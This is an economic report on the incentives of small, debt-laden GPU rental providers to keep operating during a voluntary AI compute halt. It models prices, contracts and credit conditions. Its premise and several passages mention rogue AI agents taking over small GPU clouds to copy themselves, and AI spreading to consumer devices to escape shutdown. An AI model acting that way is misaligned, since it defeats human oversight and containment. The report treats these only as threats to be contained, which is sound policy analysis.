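# Economic incentives for small GPU providers to defy a voluntary AI halt

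## What would a voluntary AI halt ask of a small GPU provider?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many calculations at once. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs or similar specialised chips. Most users cannot afford a large number of them, so many rent. Providers quote prices per GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

In a voluntary AI halt, providers would be asked to stop some or all AI computing but would be free to refuse. In the case considered here, the largest cloud companies respond to an emergency, such as an AI system running outside anyone's control, by stopping their AI workloads and asking every other provider to do the same. Smaller companies, many of them in debt, would then have to decide whether to switch off the machines that bring in their income. This report calls a provider that keeps running an outsider. No such halt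 has happened, so any analysis of one relies on market data, economic theory and comparisons with other industries.

Even a few providers outside the halt could matter. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that rogue AI agents would try to take over a small GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes the warning alongside the firm's own tests of these companies' security.

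### Who rents out GPUs, and on what terms

The large clouds, also called hyperscalers, are the few companies that run the largest general-purpose clouds. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon held 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years*.

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs, usually ones it bought with borrowed money. CoreWeave is the largest, and Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also well known. Ben Baldieri, who writes a newsletter on the trade, described two tiers below them to the data-centre news outlet DCD. Companies in the middle tier have some private contracts but may have no sites of their own, and the bottom tier is mostly resellers and brokers. A reseller may have no chips to switch off, so all it could do in a halt is stop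 selling.

A marketplace host is a person or firm that rents out its own GPUs through a platform such as Vast.ai, which matches hosts with customers. Some marketplaces offer access to a single machine, and *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that users said renting this way could feel like Russian roulette.

Providers sell GPU time in three main ways. On-demand customers pay by the hour and leave when they like. Spot customers do the same, but their price moves with demand and the provider can usually take the machine back at short notice. Reserved customers commit to a fixed term, commonly between one month and three years. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity the provider makes available, even if the customer doesn't use it.

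What a provider would give up in a halt depends on these terms. A host that sells by the hour can shut down at any time without owing anyone anything, but it can also raise its price if customers of the halted clouds come looking for machines. A neocloud with a take-or-pay contract has a fixed price, so it has little to gain from a shortage, but it may lose its income if it makes the capacity unavailable. Its lenders may also have a say. Contrary Research, an investor-run publication, describes a common arrangement in which a separate legal entity holds both the GPUs and the customer contracts, and lenders can take control of that entity if the operator defaults.

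*Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Some neoclouds get more than half of their revenue from one or two customers, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*. Asking such a company to halt is in practice also a request to its main customer.

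### How many small providers exist, and how much they hold

Nobody has a complete count of GPU providers. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tracked 124 in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025, but their list includes large clouds, marketplaces and state-backed projects. Baldieri estimated around 145 GPU clouds in spring 2025. McKinsey counts more than 100 neoclouds, of which ten to fifteen operate at meaningful scale in the United States. Differences in definition, above all whether resellers count, probably explain the gaps between these figures as much as growth does. None of the counts treats each marketplace host as a separate provider, so the number of people who would have to agree to a halt is unknown but higher than any of these figures.

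Most of these companies are tiny compared with the leaders. In November 2025, Nanos and colleagues rated 84 of their 209 providers and estimated that those 84 made up 95% of the market by volume, which leaves about 5% for the other 125.

The best public figures on total AI computing power come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the five companies' share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. That leaves roughly a quarter for everyone else. Neoclouds share that quarter with Elon Musk's xAI, state-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for their own use, so the small providers' part must be well below it.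 How far below is unclear, because Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of this remainder and builds its estimates from company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports.

The 71% includes Meta, which has no cloud division, so a halt by cloud companies alone would cover a smaller share. The figure is also based on who owns chips, but the large clouds rent some too. Microsoft, for instance, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. If Microsoft stopped, some neocloud machines would sit idle even if their owners had not decided to halt.

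More recent sales data suggest that buyers outside the largest companies are still adding chips fast. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculates in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in its third fiscal quarter, or 44%, went to customers other than hyperscalers. These customers include AI developers as well as neoclouds. The figure also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it does not measure these customers' share of computing power. Neocloud revenue passed $25 billion in 2025, with $9 billion of it in the last quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026).

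### Three kinds of halt

The narrowest halt would stop one named model. If the model is closed, its developer and a few large clouds hold the only copies, and most small providers would have nothing to do. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A provider would have to find the customers running it and end those jobs without interrupting other work, but many neoclouds rent bare machines and do not normally see what runs on them. A halt on one model might last days, until the developer repairs the fault, or be permanent.

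A second kind of halt would stop large training runs but allow inference, the running of finished models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and requiring approval for those above 10²². They estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. The same chips would take about two years to reach the upper one, according to the notes to a companion draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The ban would therefore have little practical effect on a marketplace host, but it would constrain a neocloud with a thousand H100s, which at the same rate could reach the upper threshold in about twelve days.

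A training halt would remove less business than a total stop. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, including both inference and training. Neoclouds could lose more than other providers because training still brings them more revenue than inference does, according to ABI Research, although many of their training jobs would be too small for the ban to cover. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last for decades if necessary.

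The broadest halt would stop all AI training, fine-tuning and inference for every customer. The provider would keep its GPUs idle or powered down, but could leave storage running so that customers keep their data. This would be the most expensive request but the easiest to carry out, because the provider would not have to tell one job from another. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates software for monitoring AI workloads as technologically immature, but controls over a whole data centre as ready for use.

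We can only guess how long a total stop would last. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that authorities should not lift containment measures until they have removed the threat, because an AI system that survived could start again. The end of the halt would then depend on an investigation rather than a set date. Below, a halt means a stop to all AI workloads lasting weeks to months, unless otherwise stated. In that time, a provider with loans could miss several payments but still hope to reopen.

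### A request and an order

Because the halt is voluntary, a provider that declines to join breaks no rule, faces no fine and loses no licence. The large clouds have no authority over their competitors, and a government that only asks has not used whatever authority it has. People harmed by a non-participant's machines might still sue, but their claim would be about the harm, not the refusal to join.

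A government order penalizes a provider that keeps operating. It can also protect one that stops, because supply contracts commonly excuse a seller when a government order prevents it from delivering. A provider that shuts down because a competitor asked it to will often have no such excuse, and its customers can hold it to the contract. A provider willing to halt is therefore more exposed under a request than under an order.

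The published proposals tend to favour orders over voluntary compliance. Gruetzemacher says a country should have "circuit-breakers", safeguards set up in advance to cut off a runaway process, and includes regulators' authority to mandate emergency shutdowns among them. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let an international technical body order a pause in a training run. Each member state would promise not to let anyone in its jurisdiction conduct runs above the ban's threshold, so the provider would answer to its own government.

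### What the published plans say about small operators

Gruetzemacher and Barnett et al. treat small operators mainly as places that are hard to find. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify. Class 0 measures are limited to a single facility, Class 1 measures shut down particular computing clusters, cloud regions or networks, and Class 2 measures extend to power supply and production. He warns that Class 1 measures would work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and it might have spread to consumer devices or other systems that are difficult to target. Barnett et al. similarly write that an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward to shut down, but that shutting down one that has spread across personal computers may not be feasible. They hope to exempt consumer machines from monitoring.

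The draft treaty has the most exact rule. States would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into declared, monitored facilities. Smaller holdings could stay outside if their owners did not link them together or use them for banned training. The notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explain that the number was chosen partly because few hobbyists own that much (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025) and partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. The notes predict that the search would become quite difficult below 100 chips.

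Half a million dollars is also about the least that a new GPU rental business must spend on hardware, according to an industry executive whom DCD interviewed in 2025. The limit would therefore apply to nearly every neocloud, while many marketplace hosts would fall below it. More of those hosts will exceed it as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 performs somewhat more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one standard eight-GPU B200 server is already over the limit. For small clusters, the notes suggest moving the chips into a larger data centre while the owner keeps using them remotely, and describe this as not overly onerous. It might be onerous for a company that rents out its location and service along with its chips.

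The treaty, though, would let existing AI applications continue, and an operator that had declared its chips could keep earning from permitted work.

The plans contain very little about whether small operators would want to comply. Scher and colleagues reject the voluntary submission of chips for monitoring because "some actors will inevitably refuse to participate". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for training runs above a set size, likewise holds that voluntary measures will fail because the economic and political rewards for defecting are too strong. Both judgements are plausible, but neither is supported by a calculation. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss subsidies for chipmakers, citing the 1933 US farm law that paid farmers to grow less, but mention financial inducements for data centres only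 in passing. Scher and colleagues suggest benefits for states that join, but their article on chip clusters gives owners duties and no payment. Barnett and colleagues do not analyse operators' incentives, and Gruetzemacher, writing about containment, treats data centres as infrastructure to shut down rather than as businesses with creditors.

None of the four calculates what a small provider would earn by staying on or lose by switching off. A plan that relies on inspectors and legal penalties might work without these figures, but a voluntary halt needs them because a provider may decide whether to join based on its own finances.

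## How would rental prices move if the large clouds stopped?

If the large clouds stopped, most rentable GPU time would disappear. Some demand would disappear too, because some of the biggest users would also stop. Providers outside the halt could raise their prices only if supply fell by more than demand. The size of the price change has to be estimated from theory, and market data can only narrow the range of the inputs.

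### A formula for the new price

Suppose that before the halt customers used all the available GPU time and paid a single price for it. Four numbers then determine the new price:

- r is the share of the earlier capacity that keeps running. If outsiders hold 30% of it, r is 0.3.
- m is the share of the earlier demand that outsiders could serve. It includes the customers they already had as well as displaced demand, which is computing work that ran on halted clouds and that its owners now want to run on an outsider's GPUs.
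- e is the size of the demand elasticity: the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%.
- s is the supply elasticity: the percentage by which outsiders increase the GPU-hours they offer when the price rises by 1%.

Count the earlier capacity as 1, and let x be the new price divided by the old one. Customers who would want m at the old price want m · x^(−e) at the new one. Outsiders, who offered r at the old price, now offer r · x^s. The price settles where the two are equal:

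m · x^(−e) = r · x^s

Multiplying both sides by x^e and dividing by r gives x^(e+s) = m/r, so

new price / old price = (m/r)^(1/(e+s))

The fraction m/r is the number of GPU-hours customers want at the old price for each one still on offer. The exponent determines how far the price must move to close that gap. If customers and outsiders both react strongly to price, a small price change is enough.

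An r of 0.3 is close to the share of AI computing power held outside the five largest US owners. With that r and an m of 0.6, customers want two GPU-hours for every one available. The price then doubles if e+s is 1, quadruples if e+s is 0.5 and rises by about 41% if e+s is 2. If m is only 0.2 instead, outsiders have more GPU-hours than customers want, and the price falls by a third if e+s is 1.

| New price as a multiple of the old (r = 0.3) | e+s = 0.5 | e+s = 1 | e+s = 2 |
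|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| m = 0.45 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| m = 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| m = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The formula assumes one product, but *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) describes the rental of bare machines as many separate markets that differ by chip, network and cluster size. Each would have its own m and r. The formula also treats r as fixed, but a provider that joined the halt might restart after seeing what providers outside it were earning. That would appear as a higher s and a smaller price rise, so a small price rise could mean that the halt was failing.

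### How much of the demand could move

It helps to split m into two parts. Let k be the share of their own earlier demand that outsiders keep, and d the share of the halted clouds' work that could move to them. Then

m = r·k + (1 − r)·d

With r at 0.3, an m of 0.6 requires outsiders to keep all their customers and win a large share of the halted clouds' work, about 43%. They need far less to avoid a fall in prices, because the halted clouds are more than twice the size of all the outsiders combined. If outsiders lost a fifth of their own demand, winning 9% of the halted work would make up for it. If they lost half, they would need 21%.

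Closed models keep d low, because a customer who depends on one can't run it on a small provider's GPUs. Much of the halted work also belongs to the large clouds, or to AI laboratories that would presumably join the halt. Some customers need thousands of tightly connected GPUs, which few small providers have.

The laboratories would reduce k as well, since they rent from neoclouds too. A recent case suggests how prices respond when a laboratory stops renting. Anthropic has reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips from SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models and rents out GPUs. According to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026), SpaceX is now offering the chips for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the going rate of $6.53. New chips are also due in 2027, so Anthropic's departure explains only part of the discount.

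A laboratory with a take-or-pay contract might halt and keep paying. The effect on the price then depends on whether it keeps the idle GPUs or releases them. Suppose m is 0.6, r is 0.3, and the laboratory accounts for 0.1 of each. If it halts and keeps the GPUs, both numbers fall by 0.1 and m/r rises from 2 to 2.5. If it releases them, only m falls, and m/r drops to 1.67.

Demand could fall further if customers feared being seen using a provider that had refused an emergency request, or feared that a government would soon shut it down. No data exist on how many customers would leave.

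The demand that could move to small providers comes mainly from the use of open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Open-weight models' share of the tokens (short pieces of text) that models on OpenRouter read and wrote rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. Small companies already have the skills to run these models. Over the same year, the number of firms running models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 27 to 90, most of them serving open-weight models, and more than 20 firms offered some of the same models.

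Users of closed models could also switch to open-weight ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar measured ability, but most customers stayed with closed models. In a halt, they might have to switch. That would probably take time, though. In the study's data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, more than half of firms relied on a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their use to one model. Many companies would therefore have to test and adapt a replacement during an emergency.

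Made-up but reasonable numbers illustrate how much depends on this. Suppose half of the halted work belongs to companies that have themselves halted, and a quarter of the rest runs on open-weight models. Then d is 0.125. If outsiders keep all their own customers and e+s is 1, the price rises by 29%. If they keep only 60%, it falls by 11%. If they keep all their own customers and every remaining customer of the halted clouds switches, d is 0.5 and the price more than doubles. A rise therefore seems more likely than a fall, unless the laboratories that rent from neoclouds stop and few other customers can switch.

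A large developer that stayed outside a halt could also push m up by renting from small providers. In early December 2026 Musk said publicly that SpaceX wanted to rent running GPUs from others to serve Grok, so that it could keep its own largest data centre for training. A developer that size could take a large part of the capacity small providers offer.

### How strongly customers react to price

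No published study measures the demand elasticity for GPU-hours directly. The nearest evidence concerns tokens.

Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 observations, each recording one provider's price and token sales for one open-weight model on one day. A simple comparison across all observations gave an elasticity of 0.55. This figure is too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing only providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between providers and anything that affected a given model on a given day, is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

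For a halt, the elasticity of 1.11 is best read as an upper limit. It mostly reflects customers switching to a cheaper provider of the same model, and in a shortage all the outsiders would raise prices together. The researchers note that elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a provider for customers, partly on price.

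*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, gives a much lower elasticity of about 0.06. It plotted each model's price against its use and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares models of different quality, so it has the same flaw as the 0.55 above. The figure also can't be used in the formula, because with m/r at 2 and e+s at 0.06, the price would rise about 100,000-fold, and customers would run out of money long before that.

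Converting an elasticity for tokens into one for GPU-hours lowers it again, because GPU rent is only part of what a token costs. If rent makes up half the token price and providers pass on the whole increase, a 1% rise in rent raises the token price by 0.5%, so an elasticity of 1.11 for tokens becomes about 0.55 for GPU-hours. Token prices and GPU rents are also only loosely linked. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they moved in opposite directions in 2026.

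In a summary on the investing platform Longport, SemiAnalysis similarly calls GPU demand "relatively inelastic" and argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise considerably before customers cut back. This argument concerns what customers could afford and doesn't measure how they would respond to higher rents.

The evidence suggests that e is below 0.6, so the column for e+s = 0.5 is the best guide to the first weeks of a halt, when outsiders could add few machines. In that column, prices would quadruple if m is 0.6. With supply fixed, the remaining customers would pay twice their earlier total bill for half the GPU time. Many would find that painful, but some could afford it if SemiAnalysis is right about the returns.

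Prices also fall more steeply when elasticities are low. With m at 0.2, the same column shows a drop of 56%. Prices have a floor, because a provider would switch a GPU off before renting it out for less than the electricity costs.

### GPU rental prices in 2026

The price these multiples would apply to has itself changed a lot. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the chip with the longest price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces. Its composite H100 price fell from $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 by July 2025. A shortage developed in early 2026. The typical range for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.45–2.00 in December 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April.

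Prices rose a second time in late summer. The H100 rented for $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The figures come from an index of completed rentals published by Ornn, a trading platform for computing time. Companies that could not get enough of the newest chips were apparently renting older ones.

The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, calculates that its H100 price had risen from $2.95 in May to $4.50, and its price for the much newer B300 from $6.10 to $9.50. Scott adds that the new rates apply to a smaller part of the business than the headline suggests.

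Few customers seem to have paid that much for an H100. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was 29% higher, at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples and periods, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far customers bargain prices down. Still, a small provider that uses advertised prices to estimate its gains during a halt may expect too much.

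In the table below, the August prices are medians of the prices 69 providers advertised, as reported by Akash Network, a GPU marketplace. The September prices are from Ornn, and the November prices are implied rental prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Nvidia chip | Advertised median, August | Ornn index, 7 September | Implied price, 28 November |
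|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.38 | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.47 | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.22 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $7.98 | – | $10.85 |

The columns use different measures, so small differences between them mean little. But between early September and late November, H200 and B200 prices rose 40% to 50%, while H100 prices fell slightly. A small provider whose machines are mostly H100s missed most of the autumn price rise.

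By late November, rental prices for even the newer chips had passed their peak. SpaceX reportedly cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Parekh notes that this is about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already pay. Small customers had been paying extra because GPUs were scarce, and that premium has disappeared. Ornn's index for the B300 was down 24% from mid-October.

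Prices for long contracts then fell too. SemiAnalysis found a 10% drop in November for the B300 and the related GB300 systems, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that SemiAnalysis attributes the drop to new supply rather than weak demand. Nvidia's partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. Musk replied that large, fast clusters were still getting more expensive and that prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs, the part of the market where small providers compete.

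Some of the formula's results are plausible given past prices. Doubling the H100's price from $2.95 would bring it to $5.90, still below the composite price of late 2023. Quadrupling it would bring it to $11.80, far above any price in the SemiAnalysis series.

### What a shortage implies for a sudden loss of supply

In a market with many idle GPUs, outsiders could absorb some displaced demand without raising prices. Suppose they had been renting out only 80% of their machines before the halt. Renting out the rest would raise r from 0.3 to 0.375. With m at 0.6 and e+s at 1, the price would then rise by 60% instead of doubling.

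The market of 2026 has had little slack of this kind. In June, Burch and Margulies quoted compute brokers who put demand at 50 times supply. That figure is anecdotal and probably counts the same buyer several times, but other details in their article also suggest that supply was tight. Owners of used GPUs were keeping them instead of selling, and nearly every shared data centre in the United States and Canada was full. A new B300 server took 8 to 16 weeks to arrive, so an outsider that ordered more machines on the first day of a halt would have to wait months for them and might have nowhere to put them. Nvidia might also stop shipping in an emergency.

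For these reasons, s would be close to zero at first, and any extra supply would have to come from existing machines. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they committed to but no longer need. Higher prices would bring more of these servers onto the market. November's price cuts show that the shortage is easing, but the new capacity behind them is small compared with the loss of 70% of all supply.

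A shortage doesn't always raise the listed price. When on-demand H100s sold out in early 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite price stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March. Providers had run out of machines to sell at their usual rates, and customers had to wait or sign longer contracts. In a halt, some providers outside it would probably raise prices, while others would probably keep them and choose among the waiting customers.

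Being able to choose their customers would itself be valuable to small providers. Burch and Margulies describe a market in which customers with good credit go to the large providers and small providers get the rest. In a halt, a large company that would never have considered a small provider might need one. The provider could then replace a startup that may not pay with a customer whose name would impress a lender.

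The published indices might also be slow to show a jump. SemiAnalysis's index gives large clouds more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. When a source stops reporting, the index carries its last price forward for a limited time, and it rejects any price that has jumped implausibly far. These rules make sense in normal trading, but in the first hours of a halt they could keep closed clouds' old prices in the index while excluding the current prices of those still open. To gauge how strongly outsiders were tempted, a government would have to look at individual offers.

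### Why spot prices would move before contract prices

Most of an outsider's GPUs may already be under contract at a fixed price. The holders of those contracts keep their machines and their rates, so everyone else has to compete for what is left. Let c be the share of outsiders' GPUs under contract, and assume that the holders use everything they pay for. The price of the remaining machines then changes by

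((m − r·c) / (r·(1 − c)))^(1/(e+s))

With r at 0.3, m at 0.6 and e+s at 1, the price doubles if no GPUs are under contract, triples if half are, and rises sixfold if 80% are. Contracts can also magnify a fall in price. If m is 0.2 instead and 80% of the GPUs are under contract, the contracts cover more than all the remaining demand, and a provider with free GPUs might find almost no customers.

Contract holders would soften these extremes. A customer paying $2.50 an hour under an old contract while the spot price is $10 has a strong reason to sublet if the contract allows it. The profit would then go to the customer rather than the provider.

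Evidence from 2026 broadly suggests that spot prices move first. In April, Tunguz used Ornn's data to estimate that they lead contract prices by about 90 days. Prices fell in the same order in autumn, but with a shorter delay. Ornn's B300 index peaked in mid-October, and SemiAnalysis recorded the first fall in contract prices in November. The spring shortage is a partial exception, because one-year H100 contract prices rose by nearly 40% while the composite stayed flat, although this may only reflect a lack of on-demand machines to price.

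Contract prices would catch up faster if more contracts ended during the halt. Burch and Margulies say few buyers will commit for more than 12 months. If a provider's contracts all last a year and end at regular intervals, about a quarter come up for renewal in any three months. A halt of a few weeks would leave nearly all of that provider's income unchanged, but a marketplace host that rents by the hour could charge the new price the same day.

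Rental prices would also depend on how long customers expected the halt to last. In April 2026, a curve of expected future GPU prices from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks computing prices, showed that some companies were paying more for long contracts than for on-demand machines because they feared being left without any (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Customers who expected a halt to last for months might also pay more for long contracts. Those who expected the large clouds back within weeks would pay almost any hourly price in the meantime but would refuse to sign for a year. An indebted provider could then earn a great deal for a short time without gaining the long contract that its lenders want.

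## What would stopping cost a provider that has borrowed to buy its GPUs?

A provider that switches off its GPUs saves little besides electricity. Rent, wages and loan payments continue, and some customers may be entitled to refunds. For a company that borrowed most of the price of its machines, the loan payments are likely to be the largest of these bills. Such loans also became harder to refinance in late 2026, because lenders grew wary of neoclouds just as many neoclouds needed more money.

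### How lenders size and price a GPU loan

Kruppa reports in *Chip-Backed Borrowing Boom Propels AI Computing Startups* that AI computing startups have borrowed more than $20 billion against their chips. One of them, Fluidstack in London, got approval to borrow more than $10 billion.

A separate entity often holds the GPUs and the customer contracts, and collects the customers' payments. It pays the lenders first and passes the rest to the operating company, which has to pay its overheads, its other debts and whatever part of the equipment cost the loan didn't cover.

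Lenders look mainly at who will rent the GPUs. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay on an investment firm's website, reports that a word search of the agreement for CoreWeave's August 2026 loan found no terms that a lender would use to value old hardware, such as "appraisal" or "residual value". Lenders expect the customer's contract payments to repay them without a sale of used chips, so the same hardware costs far more to finance when the customer is financially weaker. The table gives Data Gravity's figures for 2026 as margins over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in US dollars.

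| Borrower and customer | Margin over SOFR (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, one large customer with a strong credit rating | 2.25 |
| Nebius, first secured loan | 2.50 |
| Lambda, customer with a strong credit rating | 3.00 |
| CoreWeave, two customers with weaker credit | 4.50 |
| CoreWeave, three-year contracts | 5.50 |
| Small neocloud without a highly rated customer (quotes) | 8.00–9.00 |

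Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that a margin of 2.25 points meant a total rate of about 5.9%. On that basis, a small neocloud would have paid roughly 12% to 13%, if it could borrow at all. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders had almost no interest in deals without a five-year commitment from a large cloud. The few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals sometimes asked customers to pay for the whole contract in advance, and used that money to buy the GPUs.

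Lenders decide how large a loan can be by dividing the cash a project will generate in a period by the interest and principal due in that period. Banks want a ratio of at least 1.3, which usually limits the loan to 70–80% of the equipment's value. At 1.3, the project's cash can fall by 23% before the borrower misses a payment. The cash left after a full year of loan payments is less than three months of the project's normal cash, so it would not last through a long halt, and rent and wages during the halt would use it up sooner.

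Lenders also typically want full repayment within three to five years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The credit news service 9fin reports that CoreWeave's investors liked a loan that repaid all its principal in instalments, because they worried about what the chips would be worth later. These terms make the monthly payments large, and a provider that has stopped has no income to cover them.

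### The credit squeeze of late 2026

Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to a chart Parekh published. Borrowing had also become more expensive. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* noted that the US Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates and that investors expected another increase.

In early October, some banks and asset managers asked for more protection than Nvidia had first offered them in a financing programme for computing capacity. *芯片的大买主们，快没钱了？* (俊熹, 2026) connects this to a disagreement over how long chips stay valuable. Banks usually write a GPU's value down over three or four years, while Nvidia argues that its best chips can earn money for up to ten.

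Investors' opinion of CoreWeave's debt changed quickly. Those who bought its June bonds at issue earned a yield of about 9.7%, but by mid-October the price had fallen so far that new buyers would earn about 15%. On 25 November the company's notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9% and traded near 74 cents on the dollar, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026). Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while participants in the market for riskier bonds waited for the US midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A loan that short has to be replaced within a year.

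On 25 October Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He predicted mass closures and mergers among more than 200 neoclouds. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) treats the post as confirmation of a credit crisis. But Musk was not a neutral observer, since SpaceX competes with these companies and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. Three days earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who sells to neoclouds, had described the problem more mildly as a lack of working capital in a market with very strong demand.

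Some providers could still borrow. 俊熹 reports that HIVE, a smaller provider, borrowed $129 million against a contract with the AI developer Cohere. In late November CoreWeave was preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion against a contract with Meta, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, more than ten points below the yield on CoreWeave's own notes. Even borrowers with famous customers faced stricter terms, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of Reuters reporting. A small provider with neither a famous customer nor other income was in the worst position.

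A provider that borrows to buy GPUs can suffer even if its interest rate stays the same, because a lender can reduce its advance rate, the share of the purchase price it will fund. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million in mid-2025. If a lender cut its advance rate from 80% to 50%, the provider would need more than $15 million of its own money instead of about $6 million. That would probably leave it little cash to cover its expenses during a halt, and it could not count on a new loan in such a tight lending market.

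### Why firms can run out of money while rents rise

A provider earns no more from rising rents on a GPU that is under contract at a fixed price. It must also spend cash on new capacity long before that capacity earns any. In the second quarter of 2026, 俊熹 reports, CoreWeave's operations brought in $679 million, but it spent $6.42 billion on equipment and property. Its net interest was about $640 million, a quarter of its revenue. The company had $104 billion of contracted revenue still to come, but "a large revenue backlog is not cash," Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told Gibson.

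In October, CoreWeave pointed out to its critics that most of its debt is supported by long customer contracts, and that income from those contracts would repay the related loans even if no customer renewed. That argument is reasonable while its machines are running, but it doesn't apply in a halt, because the contracts bring in that income only while CoreWeave delivers the service.

Feeley expects neoclouds to fail when they have to refinance, rather than for lack of demand. In Feeley's hypothetical example, a $1 billion cluster carries $700 million of debt. After two years the chips have lost 57% of their value, in line with the fall in H100 rents between late 2023 and October 2025, so they are worth $430 million. But the example leaves out repayments. If the borrower were repaying the principal in equal instalments over five years, it would owe $420 million by then, slightly less than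 the chips were worth. The argument is stronger for bonds and bridge loans, which fall due all at once, than for the instalment loans that finance most GPU clusters.

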